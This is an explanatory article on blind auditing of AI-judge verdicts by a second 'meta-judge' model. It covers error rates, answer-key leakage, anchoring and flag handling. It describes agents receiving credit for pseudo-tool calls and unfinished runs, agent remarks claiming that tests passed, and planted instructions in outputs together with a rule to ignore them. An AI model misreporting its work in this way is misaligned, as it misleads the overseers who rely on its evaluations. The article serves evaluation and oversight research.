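# Auditing an AI judge's verdicts with a second model that has no answer key, and measuring how well the audit works

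## What it means to audit a verdict without the answer key

AI systems produce far more output than people can grade, so developers often have a large language model (LLM) do the grading, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge makes mistakes too, and one way to look for them is to ask another model, called a meta-judge, whether the judge's verdict should stand. This review is a blind audit when the meta-judge has no access to the correct answers, either because someone withholds them or because nobody has them.

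*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes a school arithmetic problem about the distances that a character called Brian covers and changes one detail, so that a comparison with his total over seven days becomes a comparison with his distance on a single day. A model that overlooks the change can still apply the old method and get 35, which is wrong. Suppose that a grading model passes the answer because the steps look tidy. A meta-judge then receives the problem, the answer and the pass, and has to say whether the pass is sound without being told that 35 is wrong.

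The judge is the grading model, and the verdict is its decision to pass or fail an output. A judge can also be a program that runs tests on submitted code, rather than a language model. A false pass is a wrong output that the judge passes, and a false fail is a correct output that it fails. The meta-judge flags a verdict by labeling it wrong or unsupported. The answer key is the trusted record of which outputs are correct, whatever its source.

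Even a trusted answer key can contain errors. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, wrong reference answers affect 11 percent of solutions in the programming benchmark HumanEval and about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from mathematical solutions. False fails can be common as well. The same review cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5 percent were correct. Most audits nevertheless start with the passes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), a study of panels of judges that check factual claims, gives the usual reason, which is that a rejection already blocks a bad claim, while a wrong acceptance lets it through.

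### The four outcomes of an audit

Any output that the judge passed is either wrong or correct, and the meta-judge either flags the pass or lets it stand.

| | Meta-judge flags the pass | Meta-judge lets the pass stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | caught false pass | missed false pass |
| **Output is correct** | false alarm | correct pass, left alone |

The catch rate is the share of false passes that the meta-judge flags, so it uses only the top row. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct passes that the meta-judge flags, so it uses only the bottom row. Precision is the share of flagged passes that are false, so it uses only the left column. The base rate is the share of all passes that are false, which depends on the judge and the material it judges, not on the meta-judge.

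For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, human annotators labelled 300 answers that a judge had also graded. The judge had passed 197 of them, and 7 of those passes were wrong, a base rate of about 3.6 percent. (Its accuracy of 92.67 percent implies 22 errors in all, so the other 15 were false fails.) A hypothetical meta-judge that flags 5 of the 7 false passes and 19 of the 190 correct ones has a catch rate of 71 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. But only 5 of its 24 flags are right, a precision of 21 percent, so somebody who acts on every flag will overturn nearly four good verdicts for each bad one.

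These names replace "false positive" and "false negative", which have opposite meanings in different papers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls a wrong program that passes its tests a false positive. Zhou and Lin call a wrong claim that a judge accepts a false negative, because they are trying to detect errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which examines judges of answers based on retrieved documents, an apparent false positive occurs when a judge flags an answer that avoided the false claim the researchers tried to induce. Before comparing rates from two papers, a reader has to check which cell of the table each rate refers to.

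### Tests and use

Blind audits happen in two situations, and the table can be filled in for only one of them.

To test a meta-judge, experimenters hide the answer key from it, collect its flags, and then compare them with the key. Agrawal and colleagues say that in their method, which chooses among several candidate answers, the reference answer "enters at scoring and nowhere else". Zhang ran this kind of experiment on programs that small language models had written for simple tasks. Each task came with about three tests, which served as the judge. A second set of roughly a hundred tests per task then identified programs that had passed the first tests but failed the new ones. Some failed only because the extra tests were faulty, so Zhang sorted the cases again using written rules and human adjudication. Across three model families, between 45 and 63 percent turned out to be wrong code.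 Two much larger models then read programs from two of the families without running them or seeing the key.

Zhang measured the AUC, the chance that the reader finds a randomly chosen false pass more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct pass, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 0.902 and 0.885 on the two families, and GPT-5.6 reached 0.959 and 0.958. Ranking the programs by length alone gave 0.672 and 0.634, so the readers were detecting much more than length.

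When an AI judge is in use, nobody has an answer key. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes an audit without one. A judge scores each agent's run, and a separate meta-judge reviews the positive scores that meet certain fixed trigger rules. The meta-judge reads the task, the record of what the agent did, the finished files, the scoring rubric and the judge's reasons, and any score it finds unsupported drops to zero. It flagged 143 scores, many of them cases where the judge had mistaken plausible text for completed work. These flags are useful, but their number alone gives neither the audit's precision, since some flags may be mistaken, nor its catch rate, since it leaves out the false passes that the meta-judge missed.

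People who run audits in deployment want test results because they can calculate a catch rate only where an answer key exists. They then have to apply that rate where there is no key. This is reasonable only if the meta-judge worked under the same conditions in both settings, and the first condition is that it had no knowledge of the key.

It takes some care to ensure that the auditing model has not already seen the test material. GPT-5.6 had reviewed Zhang's code repository for an unrelated reason before the test. Zhang removed the six tasks it had demonstrably inspected but could not rule out that it remembered more, and therefore bases the conclusion on DeepSeek's lower scores. Agrawal and colleagues had a less obvious problem. The model that checked the answers had earlier helped validate the altered problems, so it had already solved all of them correctly. They therefore report results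 for the unaltered problems separately, and on those the checker still beat a majority vote by 2.8 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

An auditor that openly receives the answer key only has to compare the verdict with the key, and doing this well is little evidence that it can find flaws itself. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-120b acts as a "meta-verifier" that compares another model's assessment of a proof with notes written by mathematicians. Its scores matched those of human experts 96.7 percent of the time. When the same model had to assess the proofs without the notes, it rejected only 38.7 percent of the invalid ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first task is to compare two assessments and the second is to find a flaw in a proof.

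Zhou and Lin offer a closer comparison, testing the same judges on the same claims with and without reference texts. Three small models judged factual claims with an altered number. Without reference texts, all three accepted 15.9 percent of the false claims; with a trusted text that settled the matter, they never did so. The edits were small and the texts directly contradicted them, so this result is close to the best a reference can achieve.

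References do not always help. On claims that contradicted themselves, the panel accepted about 1 percent of the false ones without references and 13.8 percent with them. So an auditor's result with the answer key is not a safe upper limit on how well an auditor can do without it.

### Votes, meta-evaluation and synthetic tests

In an audit, the meta-judge gets an existing verdict and looks for grounds to uphold or overturn it, whereas in a vote each judge answers the original question separately and the count decides. The difference matters when the judges agree. In Zhou and Lin's data, the judges unanimously accepted false number claims about three times as often as they would have if they had erred independently, and claims with altered names about eighteen times as often. A common safeguard sends a case for further checking only when the judges disagree. On held-out number claims, this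 cut the share of false claims accepted from 42.7 to 20.1 percent and could cut it no further, because the judges had accepted all the remaining false claims unanimously. A meta-judge can examine a unanimous pass, though it may share the judges' error and accept the false claim too.

Meta-evaluation compares a judge with human labels to measure how good the judge is, as *AMA-Bench* does with 300 labelled answers. It produces a score for the judge but doesn't change the verdicts outside the labelled sample. The score can also be misleading. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studies judges of code summaries and similar texts, finds that merging the ratings of people who disagree into one label often makes a model judge appear to match or surpass humans.

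Replacing the human labels with a second model does not fix this. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, used a small model, phi4-mini, to re-judge 874 items that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already judged. The two models agreed on 698. On each of the other 176, either model could be wrong, so the study uses human adjudicators and avoids the terms "false positive" and "false negative".

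The last confusion comes from the word "meta-judge". *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses it for a model that damages good reference texts to a known degree, so that researchers can check whether automatic quality scores fall as the damage increases. The known levels of damage serve as an answer key. An audit could use the damaged texts as test cases, but the model that makes them doesn't review any verdicts.

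### From training method to audit

The term "meta-judge" came into circulation with *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to improve a model without new human labels, not to audit one. Wu and colleagues used a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in three roles. As actor, it wrote several responses to each prompt. As judge, it scored each response out of five, eleven times. As meta-judge, it compared pairs of judgments of the response whose scores varied most, seeing each pair in both orders, to decide which judgment was more accurate. Wu and colleagues then trained the judge on the best and worst judgments, and the actor on the best and worst responses.

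After four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, adjusted for length. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5 percent. This shows that the meta-judge's choices were useful for training, but not that they were right. Wu and colleagues also measured how well the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 and with people, but they did not score the meta-judge against an answer key. They did report that by the second round, when two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 97.7 percent of the time. A meta-judge with that bias would confirm almost every verdict in an audit of passes.

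Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* that earlier work had assessed meta-judging only by its effect on the judge. They scored their own meta-judges directly against hidden labels.

Training was still the main use. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults that a verifier reports in a proof really exist and justify its score. They remark that this is easier than finding faults from scratch. Reported faults give the auditor a list to check, whereas after a clean pass it must search for whatever the judge overlooked. *ScalePRM* (2025) does prompt for that search, by having each step that the verifier called correct checked for a missed error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a system for olympiad mathematics, also has a meta-verification prompt, but uses it only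 to produce training examples.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey from January 2026, defines the meta-judge as a "judge of judges" that receives the prompt, the answers and the judge's evaluation. It describes the research as sparse, and its summary of results covers only four studies, including those of Wu and Li. The meta-judges in these studies perform different tasks. Some score a judgment, while others pick the best from a pool or write a new verdict out of several.

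Silva and colleagues conclude that adding layers of model judges has limited value, because the models share biases and meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth. Their warning about shared errors is fair, but the general claim looks too strong after Zhang's test. In that test, models that had no answer key and couldn't run the code ranked real bugs as more suspicious than sound programs about nine times in ten, though the bugs came from models far smaller than the ones reading them.

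## Deciding what the meta-judge sees and what it is asked

The instruction "check this verdict" can mean at least three things. The meta-judge could check whether the verdict is right, whether the judge's reasons support it, or whether the evidence supports it. The evidence is the task, the output and any records or documents the meta-judge can read. Anyone setting up an audit has to choose between these checks before choosing the inputs, because the choice determines both what the meta-judge needs to see and what a flag means.

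### Three questions about one verdict

In the arithmetic problem about Brian, 35 is wrong because the comparison concerns a single day. Suppose the judge passes 35, explaining that the problem compares a distance with Brian's seven-day total and that the solution uses this total correctly. The verdict follows from these reasons, but the first reason is false. A meta-judge can catch the mistake if it rereads the problem, but not if it checks only whether the verdict follows from the reasons.

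Other combinations occur as well:

| Situation | Do the reasons support the verdict? | Does the evidence support it? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge misreads the problem and passes 35 | yes | no | no |
| The judge passes a correct answer because the layout is neat | no | yes | yes |
| The judge passes an answer that agrees with an outdated document | yes | yes | no |

In the last case the mistake is in the evidence, so a meta-judge that relies on the same document will repeat it.

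Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, built an auditor that checks only whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. In their experiments, a judge decides whether an answer to a medical or scientific question meets one item of a rubric, and explains its decision. The model GPT-OSS-120B then reads the answer, the rubric item, the explanation and the verdict. It must count a positive verdict as consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the item, and a negative verdict as consistent if the explanation names at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient. Its instructions don't include checking whether the explanation is true. In the version for numerical scores, the auditor must not mark an explanation and score as inconsistent merely because it would have graded the answer differently.

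Suppose the item requires a warning about constipation, and the judge writes that the answer contains one when it doesn't. The judge's explanation fully supports its positive verdict, so an auditor that follows its instructions approves, even though the answer in the auditor's prompt shows that the verdict is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured correctness separately, by comparing the verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. These labels are model opinions rather than a human answer key, and one of the three voters was the same model as the auditor. The two measures diverged when the judges wrote the verdict before the explanation. Consistency was higher than with the opposite order in seven of eight settings, but the judges also became more lenient, recognizing more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those it failed. A judge can fit an explanation to a decision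 it has already made, so it can score high on consistency and still give more false passes.

A consistency check is still useful because it catches a judge that names a missing requirement and then passes the answer anyway. But its flags mean that the judge's reasoning doesn't support the verdict, not that the verdict is wrong, so an audit that collects both kinds of flag should record them separately. A catch rate calculated from consistency flags would mostly measure how carefully the judge writes.

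### What each input contributes

Seeing the task lets the meta-judge work out its own answer and notice when the judge has misread the question. The meta-judge needs the whole task, including any earlier conversation turns and attachments, or it may fault an output for following an instruction that the meta-judge cannot see. However, the meta-judge may solve the task wrongly and then assess the output against that wrong answer.

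The meta-judge needs the output to judge correctness, but fluent outputs look good in isolation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used responses to 5,000 prompts to test how well twelve judge models rate a single response with no reference answer. The ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. A meta-judge that only gives the output a general score will probably do the same, which is a reason to ask it for a specific error and where it occurs. Outputs can also contain text that works as an instruction to the reader. In one of their grading prompts, Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to treat the answer as untrusted content and ignore any instructions in it, and an audit prompt needs the same precaution.

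When the output comes from an AI agent, the execution record shows which commands it ran and what they returned. A meta-judge that sees both this record and the finished files, as in *OmniStepBench*, can check whether the agent did the work it describes. But the record also contains the agent's own commentary, so the prompt should tell the meta-judge to treat the test program's printed result as evidence, and not the agent's remark that all tests passed. Records can also be very long, and shortening them may remove the one line that would have exposed a false pass.

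A rubric turns a vague request into a list of checks. Some items describe faults, so meeting them is bad. For an item such as "fails to give the user accurate information", the right verdict on an accurate answer is "not met", and a meta-judge that overlooks this will flag correct verdicts. Putting all the items into one prompt is also risky. When Zhang and colleagues did this, accuracy was lower than with a separate call for each item in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges became more lenient at every position in the rubric, especially in the early and middle parts. An audit that combines items to save calls may therefore catch fewer errors.

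Some audits can add evidence that neither the judge nor the agent supplied. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) have a model write up to three Wikipedia queries from the question alone. A second call condenses about 4,000 characters of passages into a short note, or reports that they do not settle the question. If the queries also drew on the answer under review, a wrong answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia might bring up pages about Sydney and seem better supported as a result.

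Such notes raised judges' scores for 26 answers that human annotators found correct but that had been marked wrong against an incomplete reference list. Judges with only the list gave these answers mean scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Feng and colleagues' full grader also uses the reference list, so it is not blind, but a blind audit could use their search method unchanged.

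### Showing the verdict at once or later

The remaining inputs are the judge's verdict and reasons. The easiest design is to put them in the prompt with everything else. The reasons give the meta-judge specific claims to check, but seeing the verdict can bias it toward agreeing.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measures the strength of this suggestion. It compares judges told nothing about earlier grading, judges whose prompt mentions a revision, and judges whose prompt also includes an earlier score as background information. On industry data with human labels, the background information blocked 48 percent of error corrections and changed 10.18 percent of correct judgments to the wrong label it contained. In the models and tasks examined most closely, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its exact value, at least among low scores. Replacing a confident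 verdict with a hesitant one may therefore not help much.

If a pass had the same effect in an audit, a meta-judge that could catch 60 of 100 false passes unaided would catch only about 31. This figure is only an illustration, because the experiment concerned repeated grading, and an explicit instruction to look for mistakes might weaken the effect.

Meta-judges can influence one another in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that selection was less accurate when two meta-judges discussed a judgment than when they scored it separately, and suggest that their opinions converged during the discussion. The difference was a few percentage points on 350 judgments, so it supports the anchoring result only weakly.

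Together, the results support auditing in two steps. The meta-judge first receives the task, the output and the records, and grades the output itself. After committing to a grade, it receives the verdict and the reasons for it, and decides whether the verdict should stand. If it changes its mind, it has to quote the passage that changed it. The first prompt should read like an ordinary grading request, because in an audit that covers only passes, any mention of auditing reveals the verdict even if the word "pass" is deleted.

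The record should include the meta-judge's answers from both before and after it reads the judge's reasons. In a test with a hidden answer key, the experimenters can then calculate a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for each step. If the catch rate drops after the meta-judge reads the reasons, it is withdrawing correct flags. If the false-alarm rate drops and the catch rate holds, the reasons are correcting its errors and justify the extra call.

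The first step also needs a rule for cases where the meta-judge responds "cannot judge." It is safer to count these cases separately and report how many there were than to treat them as mild flags, which could produce many false alarms. In development tests by Feng and colleagues, 79 to 89 percent of the answers that received this response were correct, and the response was among the least repeatable when they ran the graders again.

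### A pipeline of several meta-judges

Li and colleagues used the simpler design, in which the meta-judges see everything at once. People write a short rubric, which GPT-4 expands into seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Accuracy and logical soundness have a weight of 0.2 each, completeness and relevance 0.15 each, and fairness, clarity and "impactfulness" 0.1 each. Several models then read the question, two competing answers, the judge's explanation and its decision about which answer is better, and score the judgment on each criterion. The pipeline combines the models' scores and keeps only the judgments that score above 4.5.

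Li and colleagues tried three ways of combining the models. A weighted average gives each judgment the score

Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where Sᵢⱼ is the score from model i on criterion j, wⱼ is the weight of the criterion and aᵢ is the weight of the model, normally equal for all. In a majority vote, a model approves the judgment if its own weighted score exceeds 4.5, and more than half of the models must approve. In a panel discussion, each model after the first reads the earlier reviews before it finishes its own.

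This scoring combines questions an audit should keep separate. A judgment that gets 3 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 on everything else scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. The pipeline keeps it, even though the meta-judge's accuracy score indicates that the judgment may be wrong.

The test data came from JudgeBench, a collection of answer pairs that are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, on 154 questions of knowledge, 98 of reasoning, 56 of mathematics and 42 of coding. JudgeBench has an objective label for the correct answer in each pair, and a judgment counted as right if it chose that answer. The labels therefore don't depend on anyone's opinion of the judgments. But they cover only the choice, so a judgment that picked the correct answer for a bad reason also counted as right.

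Before any selection, 61.7 percent of the judgments were right. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own judgments with a one-sentence rubric, 68.9 percent of those it approved were right. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as reviewers, the share was 72.6 percent after a panel discussion, 75.6 percent with averaging and 77.3 percent with majority voting, which required both models to approve.

The form of the question also mattered. When single models had to call each judgment correct or wrong instead of scoring it, 61.6 to 63.4 percent of the judgments they approved were right, hardly better than with no selection. A longer rubric did not always help. When GPT-4o used the long version, only 52.2 percent of the coding judgments it approved were right, compared with 59.5 percent of all coding judgments. Li and colleagues blame criteria such as fairness that have little to do with programs.

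They call the share of approved judgments that are right "precision". It concerns approvals and says little about the catch rate, because a pipeline can raise it by discarding almost everything. They do not report how many judgments survived, but the percentages allow a partial reconstruction. GPT-4o-mini judged 96 of the 154 knowledge questions correctly and 58 wrongly. After majority voting, 79.07 percent of the approved knowledge judgments were right. If that figure comes from a single run, the pipeline kept either 43 judgments, 34 of them right, or 86, of which 68 were right. (The next possibility, 102 out of 129, would need more correct judgments than there were.)

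When the pipeline kept 43 judgments, it discarded 84 percent of the wrong judgments and 65 percent of the right ones. When it kept 86, it discarded 69 percent of the wrong ones and 29 percent of the right ones. Either result may be acceptable for collecting clean training data, which is the use Li and colleagues had in mind. In an audit, each discarded judgment would be a flag, so both results imply many false alarms.

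### Grading with and without the key

A blind meta-judge lacks the input that would help it most, an answer key. Several experiments show how much worse judges do without one, though these judges grade outputs rather than audit verdicts. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent on which the labels gave no clear result. Five of the six models then judged responses with no key, with a key they had written themselves, or with the human one.

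The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed share of agreement and c the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A separate comparison covered only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, which made it possible to include its answers as keys:

| What the judges received | Agreement with people (kappa) |
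|---|---|
| Human-written key | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Key to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| No key | 0.46 |
| Human-written key altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the unrelated key made no clear difference. A correct key helped regardless of who had written it, and a wrong key was worse than no key. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers GPT-4 had supplied as keys for the existing benchmark were incorrect or badly reasoned.

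Without a correct key, judges agreed well with people only on questions they could answer themselves, a difference that the average doesn't show. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o chose the better of two responses using its own answers as the key, and kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. A meta-judge that works out its own solution before reading the verdict runs the same risk, so the two-step procedure protects against anchoring only where the meta-judge can do the task. Stronger models can answer more questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Experimenters who have a key can measure the remaining problem by having the meta-judge attempt each task separately, then comparing its catch rate on the tasks it solved with its rate on those it didn't.

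Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, include a check of this kind. They first test what a judge knows about the task, then vary whether a reference answer appears in the prompt and where. In experiments covering three languages, judges without the reference tended to credit wrong answers. Adding it changed up to 85 percent of their decisions, though the effect was typically smaller, and a comparison with a sample of human labels showed that the changes were generally for the better. For an audit, the direction of the error matters more than the size of the effect, because a meta-judge that is too generous in the same way will let false passes stand. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's decisions with and without references on a sample before relying on the judge without references.

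A judge that has the key may not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference they were given, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, no better than guessing, when the replacements were drawn at random from answers of the same type. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement was the answer the judge itself believed, which suggests that the judge's own beliefs caused the drop.

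A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on these questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Some newer models did much better. GPT-5 fell from 97.6 to 95.3 percent, and a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0 to 85.2 percent, while the ordinary version fell to 49.3 percent. The failure may therefore be rare among the strongest current models.

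These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges followed wrong keys and so rejected many correct answers. The materials probably explain the difference. Krumdick and colleagues altered full solutions to hard financial questions so that they were wrong but still looked plausible, and the judges had little firm knowledge to check them against. Lee and colleagues used short answers to factual questions, and found that judges resisted a replaced answer most when it was random or when the fact never changes. Judges seem to follow a key unless they are confident of the answer themselves.

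If the aim is to find the truth, a judge that overrides a false key hasn't made a mistake. But a test "with the key" may not show what a key can contribute, since the judge may have ignored it. And if a judge's beliefs can outweigh an answer written in its prompt, a blind meta-judge, which has no such answer, will depend on its beliefs even more. Its main protection against a confident mistake is then good evidence about the particular case.

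### Checking that the audit is really blind

The answer key can still reach the meta-judge after the field labelled "reference answer" is removed. One can check that an audit is blind by going through the exact text and files the meta-judge receives and asking whether each item would exist if nobody knew the answer.

The answer key is most likely to leak through the rubric. One of the judge prompts in Zhang and colleagues' study quotes a rubric item requiring the answer to state that oral iron supplements can cause side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". This item gives the meta-judge the relevant medical fact. If the same rubric will be available when the audit is in use, it is a legitimate input, but the measured catch rate applies only to tasks with rubrics of that kind. If experts wrote the rubric only for the test, including it gives the meta-judge part of the answer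 key.

An agent's working folder may also leak the answer, through a solution, a list of expected test results or a file name that reveals the outcome. If the meta-judge can search the web, it may find the benchmark's published answers. If the judge had the answer key, its reasons leak the label too, as when it writes that the output matches the reference. Deleting the quoted answer doesn't fix this, because the statement that the output matches still reveals the label. Either the judge has to grade again without the key, or the meta-judge has to work without the judge's reasons.

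Searching the meta-judge's input for the correct answer is a sensible start, but it misses answers that are worded differently. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact matching failed to recognize 48 of 115 correct answers, partly because of paraphrases. In a stronger test, adapted from Lee and colleagues, the experimenters put a wrong answer into the key and rerun all the automatic steps that prepare the meta-judge's input, with random choices held fixed. If the input changes, information from the key is getting through.

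This test cannot detect leaks in material that people wrote while looking at the key, because that text stays the same. For such material, the experimenters can give another model the task with and without the rubric, leaving out the output, and ask it for the correct answer. If the model succeeds more often with the rubric, the rubric contains some of the answer. Comparing the meta-judge's flags before and after a suspected leak cannot replace these checks. Lee and colleagues' judges often disregarded a reference they had been given, so unchanged flags do not show that the input was free of leaks.

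## Deciding which verdicts to audit and what a flag does

A meta-judge can catch a false pass only if it reviews that verdict, and flagging a verdict doesn't correct it until a person or a rule acts on the flag. Whoever sets up the audit therefore has to decide which verdicts the meta-judge reviews and what happens to the ones it flags.

### Choosing the verdicts

There are four common choices:

| The meta-judge reviews | Cost | Errors out of reach |
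|---|---|---|
| every verdict | one review per verdict | errors that judge and meta-judge share |
| every pass | one review per pass | shared errors and all false fails |
| a random sample | whatever the budget allows | shared errors and everything outside the sample |
| cases that fixed rules mark as suspicious | few reviews, plus the work of writing the rules | shared errors and any error without the signs the rules look for |

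Reviewing every pass also produces more false alarms. Suppose a judge passes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the meta-judge has a catch rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If it reviews every pass, it flags 70 false passes and 990 correct ones, a precision of about 7 percent. If rules instead select 500 passes for review, including 60 of the false ones, the meta-judge flags 42 false passes and 44 correct ones at the same rates. Precision rises to 49 percent, but the meta-judge catches 28 fewer false passes.

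A random 5 percent sample of verdicts contains only about 5 percent of the errors, so auditing it corrects few of them. But a random sample represents all the verdicts, and a selection of suspicious cases does not. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) reports results for both kinds of sample. GPT-4o-mini judged whether database queries matched the questions they were generated from. On 234 queries, drawn mainly from those the judge had rejected, its agreement with human labels was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.04. On 200 queries drawn at random, kappa was 0.42, so the first sample alone would have made the judge look worthless in ordinary use.

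The judge's own confidence can replace fixed rules. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) accepts a cheap judge's verdict when the judge is confident and sends the rest to a more expensive reasoning model. With a confidence threshold fixed in advance, this was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 for every verdict and cost 41 percent as much. It worked less well on pairs of answers whose style was meant to mislead the judge.

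Routing by confidence leaves confident errors unreviewed, though a review might not have corrected many of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that when the same cheap judge, Jev, was wrong and most confident, language models repeated its wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Combining Jev with a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, so routing by confidence is mainly a way to save money.

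People can also review verdicts, but their time is scarcer. *AURA* (2026) describes a method for choosing which verdicts people should verify. When GPT-5.4 judged coding answers, the method reached higher adjusted accuracy with about 101 verified examples than comparison methods did with 590.

### Acting on a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to reverse the verdict automatically. Whether this helps depends on the precision p, the fraction of flags that are right. Reversing n flagged passes corrects pn verdicts and makes (1 − p)n correct ones wrong. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, reversal reduces total harm only if p exceeds one half. If a false pass does c times as much harm as a wrongly rejected output, p has to exceed 1 / (1 + c).

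In the earlier example based on *AMA-Bench*, only 5 of the 24 flagged passes were false, so automatically reversing flagged passes is worthwhile only if a false pass is at least 3.8 times as harmful as a false fail.

Lowering the score is a compromise that works better for averages than for individual decisions. If each of those 24 passes gets 19/24 of a point instead of a full point, they total 19, the number of correct outputs, so the average is right even though each individual score is wrong. The calculation also needs an estimate of precision.

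Sending flagged cases to a person avoids most of the spoiled verdicts, but the person has to read 24 cases to make 5 corrections. People also make mistakes. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, two independent adjudicators read the same 62 disputed answers about financial regulation and agreed on only 51.

Disagreement among several judges can also determine which cases people read. Liu and colleagues had three stronger models judge each query, accepted unanimous verdicts and left the rest to people, who would have had to read 10.3 percent of the 234 queries. Kappa was 0.79 on the cases decided automatically, compared with 0.73 when a majority vote decided every query. They attribute this gain to abstaining on the hard cases, not to better judging. Adding a fourth judge raised kappa to 0.83 but left 71 percent of the cases to people. As with Zhou and Lin's panels, errors that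 all the judges share still go undetected.

### Rules, a meta-judge and automatic reversal

The audit in *OmniStepBench* combines fixed rules with a meta-judge whose flags take effect automatically. The benchmark gives 233 tasks to 42 models, for 9,218 runs in total. Programs alone grade 125 tasks, a judge (Qwen3.5-VL-Plus) alone grades 73, and both grade the remaining 35. The judge was involved in 4,096 runs.

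The researchers read samples of the judge's work and found cases where it had credited work the agent had not done. They then wrote rules to find positive scores with weak evidence. The rules use four features of a run: how much text the agent wrote, whether it wrote a file, whether it called a tool, and how many tokens it used. The rules flagged 182 scores, so the meta-judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had to review only 4.4 percent of the judged runs. It upheld 39 scores and rejected 143.

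The rejected scores fall into five patterns:

| Pattern | What went wrong | Local models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context, and the judge gave credit for the unfinished task | 86 | 0 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge mistook the answer in the rubric for the agent's answer | 12 | 14 |
| Pseudo-tool call | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, but no tool ran | 20 | 0 |
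| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 5 | 2 |
| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time but still received credit | 1 | 3 |

In one example of a pseudo-tool call, an agent had to identify the disease that killed the author of a pictured book and save the answer in a file. The agent wrote the correct answer in text that resembled a file-writing command, but no file existed. The judge still gave full credit, and an auditor that checked only the answer would have agreed.

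The 12 local models, which ran on a single graphics card with a limited context, produced 124 of the 143 rejected scores, and the 30 commercial models produced the other 19. So without the audit, the errors would have favored the local models, which were generally weaker. Because most of the rejected scores came from the local models, rules written for this setup may also work poorly on agents with more context or different tools, and the researchers warn against extrapolating.

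Part of the meta-judge's success may come from better inputs. The judge received a summary of the agent's run, while the meta-judge received the full record. A judge with the full record might have avoided some of these errors without any audit.

On the tasks with combined grading, setting a rejected score to zero also removes the points that a program had awarded. This loses little if the meta-judge is right that the agent did nothing useful, but a wrong rejection discards the program's results, which are more reliable evidence than the meta-judge's judgment.

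### What the human check shows

Human experts independently scored 100 of the 4,096 runs to test the audit. The researchers chose these runs to cover different original scores, task groups and model types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores differed by 0.049.

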